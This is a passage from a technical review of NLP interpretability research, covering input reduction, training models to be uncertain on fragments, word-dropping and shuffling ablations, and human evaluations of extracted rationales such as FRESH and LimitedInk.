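If maximum likelihood gives a model no reason to be unsure about fragments, the obvious repair is to add one. Feng and colleagues took the models they had already trained and continued the training with a new objective to maximise:

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum runs over the regular training examples, and x is an input with its correct label y. This is the ordinary maximum-likelihood term, and it keeps the model accurate on full inputs. The second sum runs over reduced examples, written x̃. H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels:

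H = −Σ p log p

With three labels, entropy is highest, at about 1.10, when each label has a probability of one third. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give only 0.39. The entropy term needs no correct label because it rewards the model for spreading probability evenly across all the labels. λ sets the weight of this term relative to the first.

The researchers ran input reduction on the whole training set to get the reduced examples. When beam search found several equally short versions of an input, they kept them all. Training then alternated between two batches of regular examples and two batches of reduced ones. They set λ, the weight on the entropy term, to 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and to 0.0001 for VQA. The entropy term probably had more influence than these small values suggest, because the researchers used a separate Adam optimiser for each term. Adam scales its steps by the recent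 size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor such as λ.

The objective treats every fragment as if it gave no evidence for any label. If "blue" is among the reduced examples for a premise about a black shirt, the model learns to be unsure, although a person would be right to answer "contradiction".

The models lost almost no accuracy on regular validation examples, and input reduction left more words than before.

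| Dataset | Reduced length before | Reduced length after | Model accuracy before | Model accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |

The reduced inputs grew longer because input reduction has to stop when the predicted label changes. When a model spreads its probability almost evenly across labels, deleting one more word can easily cause that change.

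After retraining, the Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did", with a confidence of 0.52. A person can answer that version, so the model may have become too cautious about it, given its earlier confidence of 0.78 on the full question. For the couple dancing in the street, the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" shrank to "two man dancing" instead of "dancing". The longer fragment contradicts the premise. The model's confidence in the contradiction label was 0.717, compared with 0.706 for "dancing" before retraining, so the improvement in this example came from the extra words rather than from lower confidence.

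### The repeated human tests

Feng and colleagues repeated both tests with crowd workers, using fragments from the retrained models and new random controls of the same length. The table shows the new results and the change in points from the first tests. SQuAD accuracy is again an F1 score.

| Dataset and label | Human accuracy after retraining | Change | Preferred to random control after retraining (%) | Change |
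|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 51.61 | +19.9 | 62.75 | +9.1 |
| SNLI, entailment | 32.37 | +4.7 | 50.62 | +8.3 |
| SNLI, neutral | 50.50 | −2.2 | 58.94 | +8.3 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 63.90 | +3.3 | 56.92 | +7.1 |
| VQA | 51.85 | +11.3 | 61.88 | +0.3 |

The researchers say that human accuracy rose on all three tasks. The gains on SQuAD (from 31.72 to 51.61) and VQA (11 points) exceed the 10-point margin of error for two groups of 200, but the changes on SNLI are within that margin. Accuracy on neutral hypotheses fell by two points, and the average over the three SNLI classes rose only from 47% to 49%. On SQuAD, people still scored 29 points lower than they did with full questions.

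The preferences followed a different pattern, staying the same on VQA but rising by seven or eight points in every SNLI class. This only brought entailment to an even split. The average SNLI gain of about eight points would be statistically significant if there were 200 judgements per class, but not if there were 200 in all.

### How much of the gain comes from length

After the SQuAD model was retrained, its reduced questions kept 43% of the original on average, up from 20%. People would probably have been more accurate with five words than with two, whichever words they were, and the accuracy test did not control for this. Measuring people's accuracy on random fragments of both lengths would show how much of the 20-point gain on SQuAD was due to length alone.

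The preference test compared reduced inputs with random ones of the same length. On SQuAD, people chose the reduced question 62.75% of the time, with a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 69%, so input reduction kept better words than chance would. But a preference between two fragments doesn't measure how many more questions people could answer because of those words.

The length of the reduced inputs may also have affected the preferences. When a seven-word hypothesis is reduced to one word, the random control has a one in seven chance of being identical to the reduced version, compared with one in 21 when two words are left. Ties move the preference rate towards 50%, so having fewer of them could explain part of the rise on SNLI even if the choice of words was no better.

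The VQA result looks most like a pure length effect. The reduced questions became about half a word longer and accuracy rose by 11 points, but people preferred the reduced versions to random ones no more often than before.

As a baseline, Feng and colleagues also retrained models on inputs cut at random to the same lengths as the reduced ones. This did not improve accuracy on regular examples or lengthen the fragments that input reduction left. Evidently, rewarding uncertainty on any short, broken text is not enough, and the training has to use the fragments on which the model was wrongly sure. The researchers judged this baseline by fragment length and did not test it on people. They also used input reduction both to make the training fragments and to test the result, so the improvement from training on reduced inputs may not carry over when words are removed in some other way.

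### Later ways of training for missing text

Gupta and colleagues applied the entropy term to RoBERTa, using all nine kinds of damaged text. The share of meaningless inputs on which the model kept its original label fell to 35% on average. But on some datasets, accuracy on normal text dropped by more than one point, which had not happened with the 2018 models. They found it worked better to add an "invalid" label and train the model to use it, because the model could then reject an input instead of only lowering its confidence in labels that don't apply. On SNLI, this version recognised 98.41% of the meaningless inputs and classified 90.88% of the normal ones correctly, about the same as the original model.

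Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, instead kept the original labels on incomplete text. In each training batch, they left half the examples whole and masked a random share of the words in the other half, anywhere from none to all. Across 16 datasets, these models did as well as ordinary ones on normal text. When every word was masked, they did about as well as always choosing the most common label, while ordinary models did worse. With this training, maximum likelihood rewards a model for matching how often each label occurs with the remaining words, so its confidence should fall when those words are uninformative. The model would still not match human judgement, because if most training reviews that mention Friday are favourable, "Friday" alone should produce a confident "positive".

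Correcting only the model's outputs can serve a similar purpose. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) leave the model unchanged and fit a small linear adjustment to its scores, using pairs of complete and partly masked inputs. They aim to stop masking from pushing predictions towards one class, as when a brain scan flips from "tumor" to "healthy" after irrelevant parts are blacked out. Unlike temperature scaling, the adjustment can change the predicted label. It is trained to reproduce the model's prediction on the complete input, however little of that input is left. This may make heatmaps steadier, but it does not encourage lower confidence when the remaining words support no label.

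Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, train current language models, including Kimi K2.6 and several Qwen models, for graded uncertainty. They give a model the same question with different parts of the evidence, sample ten answers each time, and record the share that are correct. They then train the model's probability of choosing "answer" over "seek more information" to match that share. Their target for confidence on incomplete evidence is therefore the model's measured chance of success, whereas Feng and colleagues aimed for as much uncertainty as possible.

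One test used questions that need three paragraphs in sequence. An untrained model given only the first two had a confidence of 0.71, but answered correctly just 6% of the time. After training, its confidence was 0.16, and it rose when the last paragraph was added. A version trained only on complete evidence did worse on every measure. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence, as in temperature scaling, made it more accurate on average but could not change how the inputs ranked by confidence.

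This kind of training still doesn't target human-judged support, because a model may already have learned the answer. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) asked gpt-4o-mini 400 SQuAD questions with and without their paragraphs. The model answered 54 of them correctly either way, including one about which team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50. By the standard of Li and colleagues, high confidence on such a question is correct even without the paragraph, but a person who didn't remember the game couldn't work out the answer from the question alone.

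## Reading comprehension with words dropped or shuffled

In input reduction, the model's own importance scores decide which words to remove, so the remaining words partly reflect that model's quirks. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, instead used fixed linguistic rules, such as dropping every function word ("the", "of", "not"). They mostly altered the passage and not the question, whereas Feng and colleagues shortened the question. In the 2019 study, BERT-large kept most of its score when only content words were left, and people judged nearly all of those questions answerable. When the words were shuffled, the model usually did better than people, but only one of the gaps is too large to be explained by chance.

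### What a surviving answer shows

Sugawara and colleagues wanted to know whether popular datasets really require skills such as following grammar. For each of 12 skills they wrote a rule, σ, that removes the information the skill depends on. They then reasoned as follows:

if f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y, then x is solvable without the skill

Here x is a question with its passage, y is the correct answer and f is the model. If BERT-large still answers correctly when the words of every sentence are shuffled, the question is solvable without word order. One successful model is enough to show this, because "solvable" means only that some solver can answer the question.

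A model's failure on σ(x) doesn't prove that σ(x) is unanswerable, because another model might still succeed. In the researchers' own tests, BERT-large scored 35.9 when the words of each SQuAD passage were shuffled, and 68.0 after training on shuffled passages. The test passages held the same information both times, so many of the first failures came from unfamiliarity with shuffled text.

A model can also answer correctly by luck. On RACE, a set of four-option exam questions, BERT-large chose the right option 34.9% of the time with both the passage and the question removed. Some correct answers after an ablation will therefore be guesses of this kind.

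### Ten datasets without grammar or word order

In five of the ten datasets the model copies its answer from the passage, and in the other five it picks from a list of options. The table shows one dataset of each kind, with F1 for SQuAD and percentage correct for RACE. The last column averages the scores on all ten datasets, each as a share of its score on the full text.

| What the model saw | SQuAD | RACE | Average share of full score |
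|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 91.5 | 68.8 | 100% |
| Content words only | 80.7 | 62.0 | 89.2% |
| Function words only | 17.4 | 43.2 | 51.4% |
| Tags instead of words | 61.2 | 26.1 | 47.4% |
| Words shuffled across the passage | 35.9 | 51.7 | 61.6% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 59.7 | 78.5% |
| Sentences shuffled, words in order | 90.3 | 66.8 | 95.4% |

Keeping only content words removes a much smaller share of the text than input reduction does. It hid about a third of the average SQuAD passage and two fifths of the average RACE passage, while the 2018 experiment removed four fifths of the average SQuAD question. The researchers also put a placeholder wherever they dropped a word, so the gaps remained visible.

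To keep the correct answer intact on SQuAD, the researchers cut each text into segments as long as that answer and shuffled the segments. If the answer had three words, they shuffled the text in three-word pieces, which disrupted it less than shuffling single words would have.

Every word of the passage and question became a tag made of its part of speech and a number, and the same word always got the same tag within a passage. One question asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared in 1858. "Virgin Mary" became "noun7 noun8", "appear" became "verb4" and "to" became "prep4". The passage contains "noun7 noun8", then "verb4 prep4" and then the right answer, "noun27 noun28 noun29" (Saint Bernadette Soubirous). BERT-large, trained on tagged text for this test, found this answer. A person could also match the pattern without knowing what the passage was about.

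Four other ablations each made one change: dropping logical words, dropping pronouns, dropping causal words, or replacing numbers with random ones. None lowered scores by more than 3% on average, but many passages contained few of the affected words. The average SQuAD passage of 148 tokens had only about two of the logical words.

Models newer than BERT-large also lose accuracy when function words are removed. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, removed them from MMLU, a set of four-option questions on academic subjects. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B fell from 43.0% to 36.5%, a loss of more than a third of its lead over the 25% expected from guessing. It still fell to 40.3% when GPT-4o removed only the function words and punctuation it classed as unnecessary to the meaning. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that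 dropping "the" has almost no effect but that dropping "a" does harm.

### Twenty questions from each dataset

For the human test, Sugawara and colleagues took 20 questions from SQuAD and 20 from RACE, all of which BERT-large had answered correctly with the full text. Annotators judged whether each question was still solvable under four of the ablations. A question counted as solvable if the annotator could find "a reasonable rationale" for an answer in the passage, so annotators were judging support, not just choosing an answer. The researchers do not report how many annotators there were or who they were.

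| What was left | SQuAD, people | SQuAD, model | RACE, people | RACE, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words only | 100 | 86.7 | 95 | 90 |
| Tags instead of words | 70 | 77.6 | 10 | 25 |
| Words shuffled across the passage | 40 | 53.3 | 30 | 75 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 70 | 70.5 | 75 | 85 |

The figures for people are percentages of questions judged solvable. The model's figures are F1 on SQuAD and accuracy on RACE.

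With 20 questions, each one is worth five points, and the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups of 20 can reach 31 points. Only the 45-point gap between people and the model on shuffled RACE passages is larger than that. Sugawara and colleagues call that gap significant and the two gaps on content words not significant, though they report no test. People's lead over the model on content words (13 points on SQuAD and 5 on RACE) is therefore weak evidence that they needed function words less than the model did.

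Even the 45-point gap depends on how the model and the people were scored. The model got credit for lucky guesses on RACE, but people did not, because a guess did not count as a rationale. If people had solved the same 6 questions and guessed on the other 14, they would have been right on about 9 or 10 of the 20. The gap would then be about 28 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

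### Four possible outcomes

A question can end up solvable by both people and the model, by only one of them, or by neither. The published percentages do not show how many questions fall into each group, but for RACE they limit the possible numbers. If people can solve 6 of 20 questions and the model answers 15 correctly, there must be at least 9 that only the model got right. The table gives the possible number of RACE questions in each group and how Sugawara and colleagues interpret each outcome.

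| Who can solve it | Suggested meaning | Content words only | Tags | Shuffled across passage | Shuffled within sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | The question is easy and does not need the removed information | 17–18 | 0–2 | 1–6 | 12–15 |
| Only people | The model does not solve it the way people do | 1–2 | 0–2 | 0–5 | 0–3 |
| Only the model | The model may use a bias that people cannot see | 0–1 | 3–5 | 9–14 | 2–5 |
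| Neither | The question may need the skill after all | 0–1 | 13–15 | 0–5 | 0–3 |

Such counts aren't possible for SQuAD because its answers can get partial credit. But people judged all 20 of the SQuAD questions solvable from content words, so each belongs to "both" or "only people".

The third row matters most for heatmaps, but it is easy to overinterpret. With tags, the model answered 5 of 20 questions correctly, exactly the number expected from random choice, so the 3 to 5 questions in that cell probably reflect luck rather than a hidden bias.

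The researchers' example of a question that only the model could solve is also debatable. The passage describes Chris Ulmer, a teacher who begins class by calling up each student for admiration and a high-five. Asked what can be learned about Ulmer, BERT-large still chose "He praises his students one by one" when the words were shuffled. The researchers say the question "appears unsolvable for humans", but the shuffled text still contains "individually", "admiration" and "congratulation", and a patient reader might well choose the same option.

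In other cases, the information is present but people can't read it. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite ten long passages as a dense mix of abbreviations, symbols, emoji and several languages. University students answered fewer questions correctly from these versions than from the originals, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high. These passages were rewritten, not cut, but they show that when only the model can answer from an altered text, it has not necessarily exploited a bias.

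### Could readers restore what was missing?

Sugawara and colleagues also asked whether annotators could reconstruct what each ablation had removed, because a question still requires the skill if someone can guess the missing words and needs them to find the answer. Annotators could guess the function words around the answer in 11 of the 20 SQuAD questions and 3 of the 20 from RACE, but the answer never depended on the guessed words. After shuffling or tagging, they could reconstruct the original in only one case. Since they still judged 70% to 75% of the questions with shuffled sentences solvable, they had presumably worked from the words alone. The researchers concede that annotators find it hard to ignore a word once they have guessed it.

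A reader can fail to restore the exact word order and still recover the content. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) used a language model to search for the most likely order of a set of words. They found that people can rarely rearrange the words of an English sentence into one that carries substantially different information. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) reports that shuffling the words of supporting facts barely affected large language models, and raises the possibility that the models recover the order internally. If they do, their correct answers don't show that word order was unnecessary.

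### Shuffled words in other tasks

The largest human test of shuffled text comes from textual entailment. For *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 shuffled versions of each premise and hypothesis, with no word in its original place. For pairs that the model RoBERTa-large had labelled correctly in their normal form, it also labelled 71% of the shuffled versions correctly. It gave the correct label to at least one version for 98.7% of the pairs, but this figure means little because random guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

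Two experts in the task, one of them a linguist, then labelled 200 shuffled pairs. They scored 58.1% and 37.8%, against 33% for guessing. The model scored 100% on these pairs, but, as in the 2018 experiment, only because the researchers selected versions it got right, so its average of 71% is a fairer comparison. On the half of the pairs that the model had labelled correctly before shuffling, the better expert scored 64.9%, with a margin of error of 10 points, and the other scored 41.1%. The better expert was roughly level with the model, although the selected versions may have been easier than average. The 20-point difference between the experts also shows that human performance on scrambled text depends a lot on who is tested.

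In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested models rather than people, shuffling the words of one sentence per example in six two-way classification tasks. In five of the tasks, models of the BERT family kept 75% to 90% of their correct predictions, and their confidence fell by only about 2 points. In the sixth, detecting ungrammatical sentences, accuracy fell to chance, as it should. The researchers assume that anyone who truly reads shuffled text would reject it or do no better than chance. Yet the model labelled one of their shuffled examples, "the film thrilling performances are 's", as positive, and most people would surely agree.

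Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers whether the damaged texts were well formed, but not whether they still supported a label. The workers called 94.2% of the shuffled texts invalid, meaning incomprehensible, and 85.8% of the texts that had lost the less important half of their words. Text can support a label without being well formed. For example, "The film thrilling performances are 's" would probably be called invalid too, even though it is obviously praise.

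Shuffling words lowers current models' accuracy on some tasks but not on others. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, scrambled the words of three models' written reasoning and had each model produce a final answer from its own scrambled text. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 89.7%, about the same as with the original order, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 91% to 62%. On programming problems, OLMo-3.1 fell from 56% to almost zero, since code depends on order. The mathematical reasoning often contained the answer itself, so a person might also have found it, but the researchers did not test this.

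### Maths problems that are "nonsensical to humans"

A study of arithmetic word problems most clearly shows the risk of skipping the human test. Newcomb and Kalita (2022), in *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers*, applied a form of input reduction to a small neural network that turns these problems into equations. For half of the problems it could solve, its answer stayed correct until more than 68.1% of the words were removed. Without testing this on people, they call problems missing over half their words "nonsensical to humans" and conclude that the network does not really reason about the story.

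Newcomb and Kalita may be right about the network, which was confident in almost all its answers, including the wrong ones. But they did not ask anyone to read the shortened problems, and some still contain useful clues. The network solved one problem from "his number0 each his number1 many", where "number0" and "number1" stand for the actual numbers. Newcomb and Kalita say this contains little or no information about the equation, but elsewhere they note that "each" may signal multiplication or division. A person who knew this came from a school exercise could at least rule out addition and subtraction.

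The network also got 55% of problems right with every noun and verb removed, and the researchers argue that too little was left for it to reason about the quantities. But most people would subtract if given one of their examples, "with number0 . number1 away . How many with ?"

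## People classifying documents from extracted words

The models in the earlier experiments had mostly learned from complete texts, so they might have behaved oddly on shortened ones because they had not seen such texts before. Some researchers avoid this by training a classifier on short extracts from the start. They then ask people to classify the same extracts. People can usually tell from an extract a third as long as a film review whether the critic liked the film, but they do almost as well with a random passage of the same length. When they have to check an answer against a text, the extracts help them hardly more than random passages do.

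### How FRESH extracts a rationale

Jain and colleagues built a system called FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), which has three steps.

1. A model trained on complete documents scores the importance of each word. The researchers tried both the gradient and attention, meaning the weights a network uses to combine information from different words.
2. A simple rule turns the scores into a rationale of fixed length. It takes either the highest-scoring words, wherever they are, or the unbroken passage with the highest total score.
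3. A separate classifier trains on these rationales alone and gets nothing else when the researchers test it.

The researchers call the rationales faithful by construction because the classifier had no other text to use, even if the scores in step 1 poorly reflect how the model that produced them works. They acknowledge that this kind of faithfulness doesn't explain why the system chose those words or how the classifier used them. The choice of words can also carry information, since the scoring model has processed the whole document. If it happened to pick "Friday" from favourable reviews and "Monday" from hostile ones, the classifier could learn to predict the label from those words, but a person reading the extract could not.

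FRESH's classifier trains on short extracts made in the same way as its test inputs, whereas the one-word question "did" in Feng and colleagues' experiment was unlike anything in the training data. So if FRESH's classifier can label extracts that people can't, overconfidence on unfamiliar input doesn't explain it.

The extracts are also much longer than the reduced questions of 2018. In Movies, a collection of film reviews that average 728 words, FRESH keeps 30% of each review, or more than 200 words on average. In MultiRC, the classifier gets a passage of about 300 words, a question and a proposed answer, and decides whether the answer is true. FRESH keeps 20% of the passage, or about 60 words, and leaves the question and answer whole. The researchers chose these percentages to match the length of the rationales that human annotators marked.

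The cuts barely lowered the classifier's scores. With the best rationales, its macro F1, which averages the scores for the different labels, was 0.94 on Movies and 0.67 on MultiRC, compared with 0.95 and 0.68 for a model given the full text.

### People in the classifier's place

Jain and colleagues took 100 random test documents from each dataset and asked crowd workers to classify extracts from them. The extracts were FRESH's rationales, rationales marked by human annotators, random controls, and the output of a 2016 method by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola that trains the extractor and the classifier together. Three workers read each extract, chose a label, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and the text's readability from 1 to 5. Workers who were unsure still had to choose a label but could mark it as a guess. The majority label counted as the human answer.

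| Extract | Movies: accuracy | Confidence | Readability | MultiRC: accuracy | Confidence | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by human annotators | 0.99 | 3.44 | 3.82 | 0.87 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| FRESH, one passage | 0.92 | 3.31 | 3.88 | 0.69 | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, separate words | 0.87 | 3.23 | 3.63 | 0.65 | 2.60 | 2.50 |
| 2016 method, one passage | 0.88 | 3.39 | 4.17 | 0.57 | 2.90 | 3.63 |
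| 2016 method, separate words | 0.84 | 2.97 | 2.90 | 0.66 | 2.45 | 2.19 |
| Random, one passage | 0.84 | 3.18 | 3.80 | 0.65 | 2.85 | 3.49 |
| Random, separate words | 0.65 | 2.09 | 2.07 | 0.58 | 2.56 | 2.39 |

Jain and colleagues correctly conclude that people did about as well as the trained classifier on both datasets, but the random controls make this less impressive. On MultiRC, people scored 0.69 with FRESH's passages and 0.65 with random ones, a difference within the margin of error of about 13 points for 100 documents. Always giving the more common answer would score about 0.57. People scored 0.87 with the annotators' rationales, so the task itself was not too hard, and FRESH's passages evidently often lacked the evidence a reader needed.

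The classifier's score of 0.67 is a poor standard for MultiRC. The classifier did about as badly with the full passage, so the small effect of removing 80% of the text may only mean that it never made much use of the text.

On Movies, the gap between FRESH's passages (0.92) and random ones (0.84) is also just within the margin of error. Critics reveal their opinion so often that most 200-word passages show it, so the 0.92 alone doesn't prove that FRESH found the decisive part of each review. With separate words instead of passages, people scored 0.87 on FRESH's selections and 0.65 on random ones, a difference far too large to be chance.

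These accuracies measure support for the correct label, which on MultiRC often differs from the model's prediction. For example, one passage explains that a mirror image is reversed, so the proposed answer that a reflection "is exactly the same" as the real thing is wrong. An extract containing only the line "The person looking back at you looks just like you" would support the wrong label. If the model predicted that label and a reader chose it too, the reader's answer would count as an error, even though the extract supported the model's prediction.

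People can also be confident on too little evidence. On MultiRC, people shown passages chosen by the 2016 method were no more accurate than someone who always gave the more common answer, yet their average confidence was 2.90, slightly higher than with FRESH's passages. Fluent text on the right subject may seem like evidence even when it isn't enough to answer the question.

### LimitedInk and the length of a rationale

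Jain and colleagues gave people extracts of only one length per dataset. Shen, Wu and colleagues varied the length in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022). They questioned a common assumption that the shortest text that preserves a model's prediction is also the easiest for people to understand. In one of their examples, a model correctly labels a text as positive from a fifth of its words, but relies on "life-affirming", which follows "not" in the original.

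Their system, LimitedInk, gives each word a value m between 0 (hidden) and 1 (shown). A classifier then predicts the label from the shown words, and the two parts train together. Besides wrong predictions, training penalises

λ₁ Σ |m_i − m_{i−1}| + λ₂ ‖sort(m) − m̂‖

The first term counts the switches between shown and hidden words. Showing the first and fourth of five words (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) has three switches, but showing the first two has only one, so the system favours unbroken phrases. The second term controls how many words are shown. It sorts the values from low to high and compares them with a target m̂ that has the required number of ones at the end. If the system should show two of five words, the target is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). Showing three words gives (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), which differs from the target in one position. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term matters.

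The researchers trained a separate version of LimitedInk for each of five lengths, from 10% to 50% of the text, so the words shown at 20% do not necessarily include those shown at 10%. The human test used 100 reviews from the same Movies collection, all of which the model had classified correctly. The random controls had the same number of words as LimitedInk's extracts and the same average number of separate segments.

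Every review therefore existed in ten versions, and a worker who saw several of them could have pieced the review together. Jain and colleagues had only told workers to ignore anything they remembered from a similar passage. Shen's team made repeats impossible by dividing 200 workers into ten groups and the reviews into batches of five. For each batch, the groups working with LimitedInk's extracts had this schedule:

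| Worker group | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Review 4 | Review 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Groups 6 to 10 followed the same schedule with random words. This way, each worker saw every length but never the same review twice. Ellipses of random length replaced the hidden words so that workers couldn't guess how long the review was. The 110 workers completed 1,169 sets of five reviews, which gives about 585 judgements for each combination of length and method.

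### What people could tell from 10% to 50% of a review

When workers saw 10% of the text, their accuracy was 0.61 with LimitedInk's words and 0.63 with random words. The margin of error for this difference is at least 6 points, so there is no clear evidence that the extracted words helped or harmed accuracy. When workers saw more of the text, they were more accurate with the extracted words than with random words, and the gap widened as the length increased. The table gives the percentages of negative and positive reviews that workers classified correctly.

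| Share of text shown | Negative, LimitedInk | Negative, random | Positive, LimitedInk | Positive, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 60 | 77 | 74 |
| 30% | 76 | 61 | 78 | 78 |
| 40% | 76 | 63 | 85 | 79 |
| 50% | 78 | 63 | 84 | 84 |

The figures for LimitedInk, averaged over the two kinds of review, are 69%, 77%, 80.5% and 81%. Most of the gain comes before 40% of the text is shown, the point at which Shen and colleagues suggest that people have nearly all the information they need. Earlier studies of the same reviews mostly extracted 10% to 30% of the text.

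At 30% and 50%, people did better with the extracted words than with random words only on negative reviews. Perhaps negative reviews also summarise the plot and praise an actor or two, so a random selection often sounds more positive than the full review. The instructions warned workers about plot summary, giving the example of a character "finding a love interest", which is a positive event but not a judgement of the film.

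Shen and colleagues also report a significant difference between extracted and random words (p = 0.02), but the test compares which labels workers chose, not how often they were right. With "positive" counted as 1 and "negative" as 2, the averages were 1.24 for LimitedInk and 1.32 for random words. In a balanced set of reviews, the average would be the same whether workers got every label right or every label wrong. With only two possible values, these averages allow standard deviations of at most about 0.43 and 0.47, but the paper reports 0.71 and 0.54. Workers could also report that an extract was empty, so a third value may have entered the calculation.

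With 30% of a review chosen at random, people scored 0.84 in Jain and colleagues' test but only about 0.70 in Shen and colleagues'. Part of the difference comes from counting majority votes of three instead of single answers. The rest is probably due to how broken up the text was, since Jain and colleagues used one long passage and Shen and colleagues used several segments. With separate random words, people in Jain and colleagues' test scored 0.65.

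### When ten words are enough

In other experiments, people have done better with ten words than with a tenth of a Movies review, which is more than 70 words. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) trained a network called L2X to pick the ten words that carry the most information about a classifier's prediction. They applied it to IMDB film reviews, which average 231 words, and asked crowd workers to infer the sentiment of 500 reviews from the ten words alone. The workers' labels matched the classifier's 84.4% of the time. Given the same ten words, the classifier kept its prediction for about 91% of reviews.

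Chen and colleagues point out that 84.4% is higher than the 83.3% that people scored with complete reviews in another study. The comparison is unfair because Chen and colleagues calculated the 84.4% without the reviews that workers judged "neutral" from the ten words, and didn't say how many there were.

*An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) does report how often people abstained. The researchers gave 30 university students ten words from each of 50 IMDB reviews and compared their own method, AIM, with L2X and LIME. LIME is a widely used method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. The last column below is accuracy multiplied by the share of reviews that students felt able to judge.

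| Method | Accuracy when students decided (%) | Could not decide (%) | Correct out of all, approximately (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90.1 | 8.4 | 83 |
| L2X | 83.0 | 12.2 | 73 |
| LIME | 84.1 | 19.2 | 68 |

LIME looks slightly better than L2X if undecided answers are excluded, but worse if they are counted. With only 50 reviews, neither difference means much, but the reversal shows that the ranking can depend on how undecided answers are treated. When a person can't decide, that is good evidence that the words don't support a label, so excluding these cases makes human-judged support look higher than it is.

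All of these figures are above the 61% that people scored with 10% of a Movies review. The samples and methods differ, but the kind of word probably matters more than the number of words. From one favourable review, AIM chose words including "enjoyed", "great", "good" and "definitely", along with less useful ones such as "emma" and "and". LimitedInk prefers unbroken phrases, so it uses part of its word limit on the words around the informative ones. Neither ten-word study has a random control, though ten random words would presumably be almost all names and function words.

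### Passages, single words and the demands of the task

Researchers often require rationales to consist of consecutive words, a criterion that *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) repeats and calls compactness. Jain and colleagues' random controls partly support this requirement. On Movies, people scored 19 points higher with one random passage than with the same number of separate words, and found the passage far easier to read. Readability was almost the same for passages chosen by FRESH (3.88) as for random ones (3.80).

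When Chen and colleagues showed people one selected sentence instead of ten selected words, agreement with the classifier fell from 84.4% to 77.4%. The sentences came from a different classifier, so the comparison is loose. The drop is plausible for sentiment, though, because ten adjectives from across a review may summarize the critic's opinion better than a single sentence does.

On harder tasks, highlighting sentences seems to help people more than highlighting words. *More Than Words* (2021) compared no highlights, highlighted words and highlighted sentences. On the Wiki dataset, where people without highlights were right 62% of the time, highlighted sentences made them faster and more accurate. Highlighted words slowed them down and left accuracy about the same. On IMDB reviews, where people scored 87% without highlights, highlighted sentences made them perform worse.

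How much text people need also depends on the task. *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022, a different team from LimitedInk's) measured this more directly. Annotators read short texts with one word missing and marked the words needed to fill the gap. Senior annotators then rated whether they could give the answer from those words alone, and whether any of the words were superfluous. The marked words passed only if their average sufficiency rating was the highest possible.

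| What the missing word tests (English texts) | Share of the text in the rationale (%) |
|---|---|
| Grammar | 29.8 |
| Word meaning | 31.6 |
| Factual knowledge | 45.8 |
| Everyday reasoning | 48.5 |
| Arithmetic | 59.7 |

In one arithmetic example, Tony plants a 4-foot tree that grows 5 feet a year, and the missing word is the number of years it takes to reach 29 feet. Removing any of the three numbers makes the problem unsolvable. A film review has no single word that is essential in this way, because a critic who hates a film usually says so several times. The ratings may be slightly too high, since the paper doesn't mention hiding the answer from the senior annotators.

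If every rationale is a fixed percentage of its text, some will be too short and others too long. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) choose the length for each text, and whether to extract a passage or separate words. Their method tries each option and keeps the rationale whose removal changes the model's output most. This fits the length to the model, but they did not test whether it also suits readers.

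A repetitive text may still support its label after the rationale is removed. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) tested this by showing people only the words that the system had not selected from beer reviews. They guessed the sentiment and could answer "UNK" for unknown. If the rationale contained everything informative, they should have been right about half the time and often chosen "UNK". The researchers' new system, trained to leave no useful information in the unselected words, came closer to this result than an older one. On Movies, people would probably do well with the unselected words from almost any extract, since they learned so much from random passages.

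### Rationales extracted by large language models

In the revised version of *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, first posted in 2024, Brandl and Eberle had four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, classify texts and then quote the words that justified the label. They compared these words with human annotators' choices using Cohen's kappa, where 0 again means chance agreement.

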